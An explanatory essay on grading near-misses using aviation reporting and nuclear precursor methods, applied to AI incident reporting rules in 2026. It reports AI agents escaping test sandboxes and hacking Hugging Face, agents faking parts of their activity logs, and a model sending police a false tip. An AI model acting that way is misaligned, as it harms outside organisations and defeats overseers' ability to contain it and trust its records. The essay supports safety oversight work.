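# Grading AI near-misses with the precursor methods of nuclear power and aviation

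## Why an accident that did not happen needs a grade

Near-miss grading scores how serious an event was when it could have caused grave harm but did not. Nuclear regulators and aviation safety bodies have done this for decades. Accidents in their fields are rare and disastrous, so learning only from accidents would provide few lessons, each after great harm. They therefore also study lesser events, such as a backup pump that fails to start or two aircraft that pass too close, and grade them to decide which deserve an investigation. AI companies and governments began to need such grading in 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) overstepped their operators' limits several times without causing a disaster.

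A 2003 issue of *Callback*, the newsletter of the confidential system American pilots use to report safety problems, described a typical case. A pilot was accelerating down the runway when a shadow appeared from another aircraft landing immediately in front. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, cites the report as an example of a danger that people in aviation know well but still overlook.

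Two aircraft shared a runway, and nobody was harmed. An airport manager could be reassured that they did not collide, or could take the event as a warning because one crew landed on a runway already in use and the pilot on it learned of this by seeing a shadow. The absence of a collision is consistent with both readings. Choosing between them requires knowing how much runway separated the two aircraft, whether the pilot had room to stop, whether a controller had noticed, and whether events would go the same way another time.

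### Outcome and margin

A near-miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not, though definitions vary. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, counts any occurrence short of an accident that affected or could have affected the safety of a flight, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed*. Tamuz uses a stricter definition, under which the event must have been able to cause harm in *slightly* different circumstances.

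Even the stricter definition covers events that differ greatly in severity. Engineers therefore use a further term, precursor, for an event that forms part of a possible accident sequence and raises the chance of the accident above a set threshold. They score the event against a particular accident, called the end state, such as core damage in a reactor or a collision on a runway. The choice of end state can change the grade greatly. A reactor that loses its outside power supply is closer to core damage than to a release of radiation into the surrounding area, because the containment building still stands in between.

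A barrier is anything people put in place to keep an event from becoming an accident, such as a device, a rule, a monitor or a person's check. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. Hospitals guard against it with conventions for marking left and right on X-rays, a protocol for signing the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet, and a second look at the record and the mark in the operating room.

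Counting barriers is misleading when a single cause, which engineers call a common cause, can defeat several of them. For example, if a clerk enters the wrong side in a patient's record, and staff rely on that record both when they sign the surgical site and when they check it before the operation, one error disables both checks. If two barriers each fail once in 100 times, and fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 times. If one in ten of those failures comes from a cause the barriers share, both fail together about once in 1,000 times, and examining either barrier alone would not reveal the difference.

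An event's outcome is what happened in the end, and its margin is what still stood between the event and the end state. The margin is harder to establish than the outcome, and the Boeing 757 shows the harm that can follow when that work is neglected. Analysts at the pilots' reporting system noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control of their aircraft in the turbulent air behind 757s. The pilots had been following at the prescribed distance, so the spacing rule that was meant to protect them had not been enough. According to Tamuz, these reports never reached the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, and those officials took no corrective action until wake turbulence had been blamed for several accidents.

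### Slices of cheese

The usual picture of how barriers fail comes from the British psychologist James Reason. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) begins with the disasters of the 1980s, including Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger and the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise off Zeebrugge. Most of the systems involved had elaborate defences that no single fault could have got through. Several faults, each necessary but not sufficient, had to coincide to cause a disaster.

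Reason sorted the human contributions to accidents into two kinds. Active failures are errors and rule violations with an immediate bad effect, committed by front-line staff such as pilots and control-room operators. Latent failures are decisions whose damage stays hidden until a local trigger brings it out. Designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff make them, often long before anyone could recognise that an accident was developing. The crew of the Herald committed an active failure when they left harbour with the bow doors open. They were also overworked and short-staffed, and management was pressing them to meet a tight schedule for docking at Dover.

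Reason took his figures from nuclear power, where an industry institute had identified 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events. Human performance problems made up 52 per cent of the causes. Operators accounted for only about 8 per cent of the total, and most of the rest came from maintenance or management decisions. On these figures, an investigator who looks only at the last person to touch the controls will miss most of what went wrong.

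*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the development of the image that made the theory famous. In a pub in 1987, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes on a napkin, and Reason added the holes. The planes came from "defence in depth", the nuclear engineers' practice of placing one protection behind another. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air accident bureau, suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese in the early 1990s. A version Reason published in 1993 added a second route to disaster, in which decisions higher up weaken the barriers directly, even if nobody at the front line makes a mistake. *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (Hopkins, 2023), a defence of the model by an Australian safety scholar, gives the losses of Challenger and Columbia as examples, because management decisions before launch doomed both shuttles and the crews did nothing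 unsafe. In a 1997 book, Reason replaced the term "latent failures" with "latent conditions" on Wreathall's advice, since a decision can leave a weakness behind without having been an error.

The best-known version of the Swiss cheese model appeared in a medical journal, in Reason's *Human error* (2000). It compares each layer of defence to a slice of Swiss cheese, except that in real organisations the holes are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". A hole in one slice normally does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let the hazard through.

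In this model, a near-miss is a hazard that passed through one or more slices and stopped at the next. Because the holes move, the slice that stopped it may have been open the day before, so a single success is weak evidence that the barrier is sound. Latent conditions, however, remain after the event, so a near-miss gives an organisation a chance to find them before they contribute to an accident.

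### What the picture leaves out

Critics object to the straight arrow that runs through the holes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls the Swiss cheese model another version of the domino model, which Herbert Heinrich drew in the 1930s. His five dominoes run from a person's background through an unsafe act to an injury, and the fall of the first brings down the rest. Leveson adds that the Swiss cheese model assumes the barriers are independent and the holes line up by chance. Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who works on accident models, classed it in 2004 as "complex linear". It includes the organisation, which simple chains of events do not, but it still runs from cause to effect in one direction. In the systemic models Hollnagel prefers, causes and effects act on each other. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* still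 groups the dominoes and the cheese as "chain-of-event" models.

Hopkins thinks it is plainly wrong to compare Reason's model to a row of dominoes, and the defence of the model is convincing on this point. The fall of the first domino is enough to bring down the last, whereas in Reason's model the failure of one barrier does not cause the next to fail. Normally the next barrier holds and the sequence ends there. Each failure is a cause only in the sense that the accident would not have happened without it.

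Leveson's point about independence is harder to dismiss. Hopkins grants that barriers are often not fully independent and that the failure of one sometimes causes all the others to fail, but he denies that this is the model's fault. His defense is fair to the theory, in which one bad decision by senior managers can open holes in several slices, but less so to the drawing, which shows separate slices, each with its own holes. Someone who grades an event from the drawing alone may multiply the failure rates as if the barriers were independent and get the one in 10,000 of the earlier example, when the true figure is nearer one in 1,000.

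Other critics find the Swiss cheese model too vague to use because it gives no way to relate its slices and holes to the details of a real workplace. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) tested how well health professionals who said they were comfortable with the model understood it, by showing them the drawing with its labels hidden. Most knew that a slice was a barrier and a hole was a failure. Only half knew that the arrow led towards an accident, and the other half thought it led to an error. Only 30 per cent recognised an active error as one of the holes. When asked how to make the system safer, most suggested fixing a hole and few suggested adding a barrier.

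Reason conceded much of this. He had already admitted in the 1990 paper that the underlying theory was vague, and that it would fail if investigators could identify latent failures only in hindsight. His fullest reply came in *Revisiting the Swiss Cheese Model of Accidents* (2006), a review he wrote with Hollnagel and Jean Pariès for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. In a passage quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, Reason wrote that no crucial experiment could refute the model, but "it was never intended to be a scientific model on that level". Larouzee and Le Coze defend it similarly, as a picture that lets people of different professions talk about the same accident. A grader can use the model to ask which barriers the hazard passed, which one stopped it, and what earlier decision had weakened them. The model supplies no numbers and doesn't show whether two barriers share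 a weakness.

### How people read a near-miss

Left to themselves, people tend to grade by outcome. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have tested this in a series of experiments, beginning with *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In the first study, participants including students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near-miss or failure. They rated the manager with the near-miss about as well as the successful one, and both differently from the one who had failed, although only chance had separated the near-miss from the failure.

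Further experiments tested whether the same leniency would affect people's later decisions. Dillon and Tinsley had students run the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover, with payoffs for their results and estimates of how likely the wheels were to be damaged. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a closing paragraph about earlier near-misses. That group chose the riskier course more often.

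A harmless outcome is some evidence of safety, but usually weak evidence. Suppose a driver thinks a storm's chance of wrecking the wheels is equally likely to be 40 per cent or 10 per cent, which makes the average risk 25 per cent. Coming through one storm unharmed should lower that figure to 22 per cent, which is hardly enough to justify a change of plan. Dillon and Tinsley found that this kind of updating did not explain their participants' choices. The participants felt safer even though they had not lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

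People's response to a near-miss depends on how they see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) separated "resilient" near-misses, which people see as disasters that did not occur, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. After a resilient near-miss, people underestimated the next danger and did less to protect themselves. When the experimenters made the vulnerability plain, the effect reversed and people took more precautions. The pattern held for people with more and with less experience of the hazard, and in settings from hurricane evacuation to deep-water oil drilling. The way a near-miss is described can therefore change how careful people are afterwards, and the organisation that had the near-miss usually writes that description.

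These findings come mostly from decisions made on paper or on a screen, with much less at stake than in a control room. The researchers also count as near-misses only events that ended well by chance, but a manager in the field has to find out whether a good outcome was due to chance.

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, with Dillon and Tinsley, examined the records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Claims Journal reports that airlines learned from near-misses that fell into a recognised category already known to cause accidents, but often failed to learn from others. AI developers have few past accidents from which to draw up such categories, so they will probably find this kind of learning harder than airlines do.

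The researchers' example of waste is Southwest Airlines Flight 1455. On 5 March 2000 it ran off the end of a runway at Burbank, California, went through a metal blast fence more than four metres high, crossed a street and came to rest near a petrol station. The pilots flew a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk". Such approaches had worked before, even though the runway is rather short for a Boeing 737, and each earlier landing had made the practice look more normal.

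Better measurement does not remove the ambiguity. Madsen and colleagues cite a month of surveillance data from four American airports where equipment tracked every ground movement. No aircraft collided on the taxiways, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision. The last column of the table shows the number of those cases divided by the number of times aircraft came near each other.

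| Airport | Interactions between aircraft | Within 3 seconds of collision | Per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (JFK) | 148,883 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis-St. Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30.4 |
| Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8.3 |

Atlanta had the most close calls and Memphis had by far the highest rate, though Memphis's five events are too few to conclude much from. Claims Journal states that such cases were 31 per cent more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but by the counts it prints they were about a tenth less frequent. Neither measure settles the researchers' question of whether an airport with many close calls is heading for a collision or has controllers and pilots who are unusually good at moving aircraft close together.

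Counting seconds is not enough to grade a near-miss, so the grader has to answer two questions. The first is how likely the accident was, given everything that had already gone wrong. The US nuclear regulator estimates this by computing the probability of core damage. The second is what stopped the accident, and aviation's method addresses it by scoring an event based on the barriers that were left. A sprinkler that engineers test every month and a passer-by who happens to smell smoke may both put out a fire in time, but only the sprinkler is likely to be there for the next one.

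## Hearing of the event: confidential reporting in aviation and reporting rules for AI

A grader cannot ask either question about an event that nobody has reported. The American aviation industry learned this on 1 December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 crashed into Mount Weather on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and gone below the minimum safe altitude. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain.

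The United pilots told their company, but according to NASA (2021), no mechanism existed for passing the warning to other airlines. *Secret is safe*, a magazine article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), says instead that United reported the event to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which said it did not know what to do with the information. So the regulator either never heard of the near-miss or could not tell how much it mattered. In both accounts, the TWA crew flew the approach without the warning.

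### How pilots report

The idea of collecting such stories predated the crash. The military had seen the value of voluntary reports in the Second World War, and witnesses at the 1958 hearings on creating the FAA had said that national incident data was needed. In May 1975 the FAA started its own reporting programme. It then handed the job to NASA, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

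The FAA pays for ASRS, but NASA receives the reports, so people can report lapses without writing to the agency that polices them. The FAA can suspend the licence of a pilot who admits a mistake, a power NASA does not have.

Anyone who works in aviation may file a report, including controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators, and they can report a hazardous situation even if nothing has happened yet. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how reports are processed. Two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read each report within five working days. They group reports about the same event and choose which ones need fuller study. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify a detail. NASA then returns the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name, as proof of filing, and destroys the original. The report goes into a public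 database without identifying details, and the code "ZZZ" replaces the names of real airports.

The returned strip is valuable because the FAA treats a report as a sign of a constructive attitude. The agency may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will impose neither a fine nor a suspension if the case meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
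- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have done.

Under these conditions, a report does not protect anyone from punishment if the violation was deliberate or the event was an accident, so the immunity in effect covers only near-misses. The deadline also depends on when a person "should have been aware" of the violation, so people cannot extend it by not looking.

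ASRS can't correct problems itself, so it sends alerts to those who can. It had sent 7,436 by the end of 2023. After one alert that year about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA also publishes lessons in the monthly bulletin *Callback*, which had reached 527 issues. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its first years. In 2023 it averaged 8,841 a month, bringing the total since 1976 to 2,068,784.

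### What two million reports cannot measure

Those totals are a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Neither that 39 per cent fall nor the 22-fold rise since the 1970s means that the danger of flying changed by the same proportion.

To turn reports into a rate, an analyst needs to know how many flights faced the same risk and what share of the events people reported. A voluntary system provides neither number. The share also varies by type of event. Someone who may have broken a rule has a reason to file that a bystander lacks, and a crew that never noticed another aircraft nearby files nothing. Analysts can therefore use these first-hand reports to learn that a hazard exists and how it arises, but not whether it is growing or is more common than another hazard.

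Analysts need a second source to estimate the share of events that go unreported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares reporting systems in nine industries, cites a study estimating that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. One central system supplied most of the reports, and at least ten others contributed. That rate is about as high as reporting gets, partly because a bird strike often leaves a mark on the aircraft. When two aircraft pass too close to each other, the only evidence is in the tracking data.

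### The close encounters near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with American Airlines Flight 5342 as the airliner approached Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US air accidents. She told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) that the helicopter crew missed parts of two radio messages about the airliner. They missed the word "circling" because of poor reception. Later, someone in the helicopter pressed the transmit key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked an instruction to pass behind the airliner. The crew twice said they had the airliner in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed both times. This arrangement had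 worked so often that a busy controller would have struggled to notice when it was failing.

It had also come close to failing before. In March 2025 Homendy announced that the NTSB had found 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial aircraft and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. Gizmodo reports that 85 of them were serious. According to FlightGlobal, Homendy said the records came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time".

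The 15,214 events over 39 months average 390 a month. The NTSB's data specialist gives the same rate for a programme that compares the recorded positions of aircraft, so the events probably came from tracking equipment, and people may have reported very few of them. The specialist's presentation, Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, shows how much the count depends on the source and on the definition of "close".

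| Source | What it counted near the airport | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Army safety records | Mishaps, near misses and hazard reports | 0 |
| Civil and military reporting systems | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters that people reported | about 1.5 |
| Tracking data | Airplane and helicopter within 500 feet | 5.6 |
| Cockpit collision-avoidance systems | Instructions to a pilot to avoid another aircraft | 15 |
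| Tracking data | Airplane and helicopter within 1,000 feet | 65.6 |
| Tracking data | Airplane and helicopter within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 |

The sources do not all cover the same years, so comparisons between them are rough. People reported about one close call for every four times an airplane and a helicopter came within 500 feet of each other, and about one for every 44 times they came within 1,000 feet. The Army's records were empty, although its helicopters had been involved. It had no programme for monitoring helicopter flight data, and few of its people took part in voluntary reporting.

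Although there were few reports, they contained information that tracking data could not supply. People had written about the complexity of the airspace, trouble with radio communication, controllers doing two jobs at once and helicopters flying above the recommended altitude. On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, with up to 12 aircraft to watch, and felt "a little overwhelmed". Tracking data could confirm the reports about altitude, since 49 per cent of helicopters on the route had exceeded the limits at least once.

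The FAA had access to both kinds of warning sign, but it reviewed near-collisions one at a time. There was no standard definition of a close encounter, and early and later estimates of the number conflicted. Some systems that could have tracked these encounters were not being used to do so, and helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had set off alarms in other cockpits. A working group of people who knew the route proposed changes that the FAA did not adopt. Staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety problems, a fear that a confidential channel can reduce but not remove. The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the FAA's failure to regularly review helicopter routes and available data.

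Preventing this would have required someone to go beyond counting the 15,214 events and decide which ones resembled the beginning of a collision and what had kept the aircraft apart each time. The 85 serious events would have been a manageable place to start.

### How AI incidents came to light in 2026

AI has no equivalent of ASRS or the radar. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but Wei and Heim found that they lacked the backing of companies and governments, and often the detail needed to learn safety lessons. In eight of the nine industries they studied, reporting relied on more than such independent databases.

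In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened. Nobody can check that estimate, because any such escapes were not recorded as incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

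A pilot in a near-collision usually knows that it happened, but an AI agent may make a mistake that no person sees. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in tests, because there is too much data for people to read. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one result. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October.

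Such delays matter legally because most deadlines begin at discovery. A company that takes two months to find an event and then reports it promptly still meets such a deadline. Under the ASRS rule, the same report might be late, because a pilot's ten days start when the pilot should have known about the event.

### Why California did not require a report

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The National Law Review puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The California Legislature kept the reports confidential by exempting them from the public records law. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries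 of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". The reason is the law's definition of an incident. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the break-in did neither. Mission Local also lists dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. That category might have covered agents that faked parts of their own activity logs, but the law excludes safety evaluations, and OpenAI was running one.

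The injury test grades events by outcome, a habit that Dillon and Tinsley found in their experiments. Under it, the state learns of events in which the last barrier failed but not of those in which it held. The exclusion for evaluations has a reasonable purpose, since developers test for dangerous behaviour by provoking it, and having to report every provoked lapse would discourage testing. But the agents that reached Hugging Face had gone outside the test, and developers often weaken a model's safeguards for evaluations, so some of the smallest safety margins occur there.

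A spokesperson for the office answered the criticism by saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Any threshold has to leave something out, and the FAA's experience near Reagan airport shows the danger of collecting more events than anyone will examine. The problem is which events SB 53 leaves out. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems* (2025) would instead have developers write a safety argument, called a national security case, before deploying a model. They would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovery. Under that rule, developers would have to report an escape from a test environment, even one that injured nobody, if their case had relied on the environment containing the model.

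Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the existing law, SB 53.

### New York, the European Union and the federal guidance

New York's RAISE Act also applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by training cost and computing power. Developers must have safety protocols, testing, regular audits and a reporting process, and the state has created an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that a threshold based on computing power misses much of the danger from agents, which depends on their autonomy, their tools and where people deploy them. Developers of downloadable models also cannot see what happens to them after release, so Matias and Zhang want reports from companies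 further along the supply chain. They also warn that the act gives some developers it covers a reason to avoid reporting.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" to the authorities. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI, finds that the EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation after a report, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. The TWA crash followed from the same lack of sharing, because one airline's warning had no way to reach another's pilots.

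The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary measures and public demands. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. Days later NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate AI agents. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Developers should also open a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to them, which would help a company in Hugging Face's position.

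The agencies' definitions will probably shape how developers describe events, so a grader should know them exactly. A control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the agents' task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a hacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed. An incident can happen in development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Under this definition, the Hugging Face break-in was plainly a control incident, although California's threshold excluded it.

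A control near-miss is an event that did not result in a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". For example, an engineer might find that a supposedly isolated test machine can reach the internet, an hour before agents are due to start work on it. The agents have done nothing uninstructed, but the risk was foreseeable, and other machines may have the same weakness.

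This definition places the near-miss one stage earlier than the usual safety sense does. If an agent escapes from its test environment and does no harm, the agencies call the escape an incident, while an engineer who scores events against a disaster, such as an agent disabling a hospital's systems, calls it a near-miss. Both usages are sound, but a company that reports "three near-misses and no incidents" in the agencies' sense is describing whether its agents obeyed, not how close they came to doing serious harm. The grader has to ask which end state the company had in mind.

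The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" calls for judgement, as does Tamuz's "slightly different circumstances", and an employee of the developer usually makes the first judgement. The agencies ask developers to set clear criteria for incidents and near-misses in advance, which at least makes it harder to choose a definition to suit an event. Hoefer notes that the guidance creates channels for sharing both with the three agencies. The details are still unsettled. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, lists the sharing of incident information among the agency's areas for future work.

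### An ASRS for AI

The closest thing to a proposed ASRS for AI is an industry plan, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It is a Linux Foundation proposal that a working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted in the summer of 2026. Developers and users of AI would report failures, mainly security incidents, to an exchange that the participating organisations would run. The exchange might later publish some findings and defensive advice if that is safe.

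Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who holds a commercial pilot's licence, filed a report with ASRS after clipping the corner of restricted airspace in California. Another radio call had blocked the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". The incident had no consequences, but it was the same sort of failure as the blocked message before the Reagan collision.

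Accascina's *Safe for Whom?*, published in CircleID, supports the comparison between SAFE and ASRS but finds that the SAFE proposal has no equivalent of NASA. Pilots trust ASRS because NASA, which receives their reports, is a public body with no commercial interest and no enforcement role. Under the SAFE proposal, the members would hold the information, and governments and standards bodies would be "non-controlling observers". Accascina would keep individual reports confidential but make the lessons public by default, with narrow and reviewable exceptions, because many people build AI outside the membership. The company whose system failed could correct errors in a report but could not be the only judge of whether publishing it was safe.

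GovAI's brief is addressed to lawmakers, and it would make more of the reporting compulsory. Its seven recommendations are:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near-misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to their source.
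5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage candid, early reporting by piloting safe harbours, which protect those who report from some legal consequences.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they have done so, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The first two would close the gap in California's reporting rules that left out the Hugging Face break-in. The fourth would have helped Hugging Face, which knew for days that it was being attacked but not whose agents were attacking it. The argument for the seventh is that reports alone would not have saved the passengers near Reagan airport.

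### Whether immunity suits AI developers

The sixth recommendation is the most contentious. Hoefer explains that developers might need protection because a candid report lays out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Other developers need those facts, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use them to establish what the company knew. Without protection, lawyers have good reason to remove the details that make a report useful.

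Wei and Heim found that reporting systems in the industries they studied rarely served both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. Few people will volunteer reports to the body that fines them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems, as at the FAA, which runs eight voluntary programmes for different groups of employees alongside its enforcement work.

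Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, raised the main objection. Flores wrote that lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies the pilots' bargain after a summer of escapes. Flores also argued that controllers and military radar operators can see what aircraft are doing without waiting for a report, while the public learned of the AI escapes only when the providers chose to disclose them. Accascina conceded the point and replied that SAFE would at least offer a common record where none exists.

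Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI did, so the objection is not quite right. Victims and cloud providers sometimes see what a developer has missed. But they see only what reaches them, and an agent that gets through two barriers and stops at the third may leave evidence only in the developer's own logs.

Flores's point concerns not only trust but also whether immunity would work at all. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace knows that a controller may have noticed, so protection from a penalty is worth ten minutes with a form. A developer whose agent misbehaved inside its own network has little fear of discovery, so it would gain little from immunity. It would gain most after a break-in at another company, but aviation withdraws protection for that kind of event.

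A voluntary scheme on the ASRS model would therefore be weakest for the contained events that a grader most needs to hear about. GovAI's combination of mandatory reporting and a safe harbour suits these events better. Because the law would oblige developers to report near-misses, the safe harbour could be used to reward full and early accounts rather than to persuade developers to report at all. Aviation's exceptions could carry over, with no protection for deliberate violations, harm to outsiders or events that the company should have found sooner.

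Applying those exceptions requires evidence. The FAA can check a pilot's account against radar data and the date on the returned strip. A regulator could tell whether an AI developer's lapse was inadvertent, and when the company should have noticed it, only if the developer had kept its logs and an outsider could read them. GovAI's recommendation on preserving data would therefore have to take effect before its safe harbour did.

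Immunity in exchange for reporting suits individual employees better than companies. The FAA grants immunity to a person, and an engineer who sees a monitor fail is more like a pilot than a corporation is. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report safety risks and requires large developers to keep an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an outside body removed names from reports and published the lessons, as NASA does, engineers at other companies could learn from the same failure. The public would also have a source of information that the developer does not control, though it would share ASRS's limits and could not show how often such failures occur.

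## Scoring an event by conditional probability: the nuclear regulator's method

The FAA had no standard way to tell which close encounters near Reagan airport resembled the start of a collision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, has had a standard way to assess comparable reactor events for more than 40 years, called the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) programme. Its staff review the reports that plants must file after certain failures, pick out the serious events and estimate how likely each was to end in core damage.

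Core damage means that the fuel has overheated and begun to melt. Fuel keeps giving off heat after the operators stop the chain reaction, so it still needs water, and most of the pumps that supply it need electricity. If a plant loses grid power, it starts its own diesel generators. If those fail too, the crew must rely on a pump driven by the reactor's own steam or on some other last resort.

### From the Lewis report to Three Mile Island

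In 1975 the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, an early probabilistic risk assessment that estimated the risk of a reactor accident by listing the chains of failures that could cause one and calculating the probability of each. The agency then asked an independent committee, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to evaluate the study. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the committee recommended in 1978 that the agency make more use of what actually happened at power plants. It wanted the agency to apply the same kind of analysis to "potentially significant sequences and precursors" as they appeared, and other experts to check the results.

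In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. The inquiry that followed concluded that the industry and the NRC had to evaluate operating experience systematically. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) dates the ASP programme from 1979 and calls it the pioneer of its field.

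Analysts could also apply the method to old reports, and their scores now go back to 1969. One score is for an event at Three Mile Island 2 in April 1978, eleven months before the meltdown there. Relief valves on the steam lines stayed open for about four minutes after a shutdown, and the temperature and pressure of the coolant dropped fast. The analysts put the chance of core damage from this event at about six in 1,000.

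### Two measures of how close an event came

The choice of measure depends on whether anything happened that could have started an accident. Suppose that lightning cuts a plant off from the grid and the reactor shuts down. This is an initiating event, and the analysts compute its conditional core damage probability:

CCDP = P(core damage, given the initiating event and the failures that occurred)

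They set the probability of the initiating event to 1, because it happened.

Suppose instead that a generator fails a routine test and turns out to have been useless for three months, during which the grid never failed. This is a degraded condition, and the analysts compute the increase in core damage probability:

ΔCDP = P(core damage during the outage, with the equipment out of order) − P(core damage over the same period, with the equipment in its usual state)

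For a single kind of initiating event, such as a loss of outside power, this is approximately

ΔCDP ≈ f × T × (CCDP with the equipment out of order − CCDP with it in its usual state)

where f is the number of times a year the initiating event occurs and T is the length of the outage in years. The analysts add up the results for every kind of initiating event in their model. If a reactor shuts down while equipment is out of order, they do both calculations and keep the higher score.

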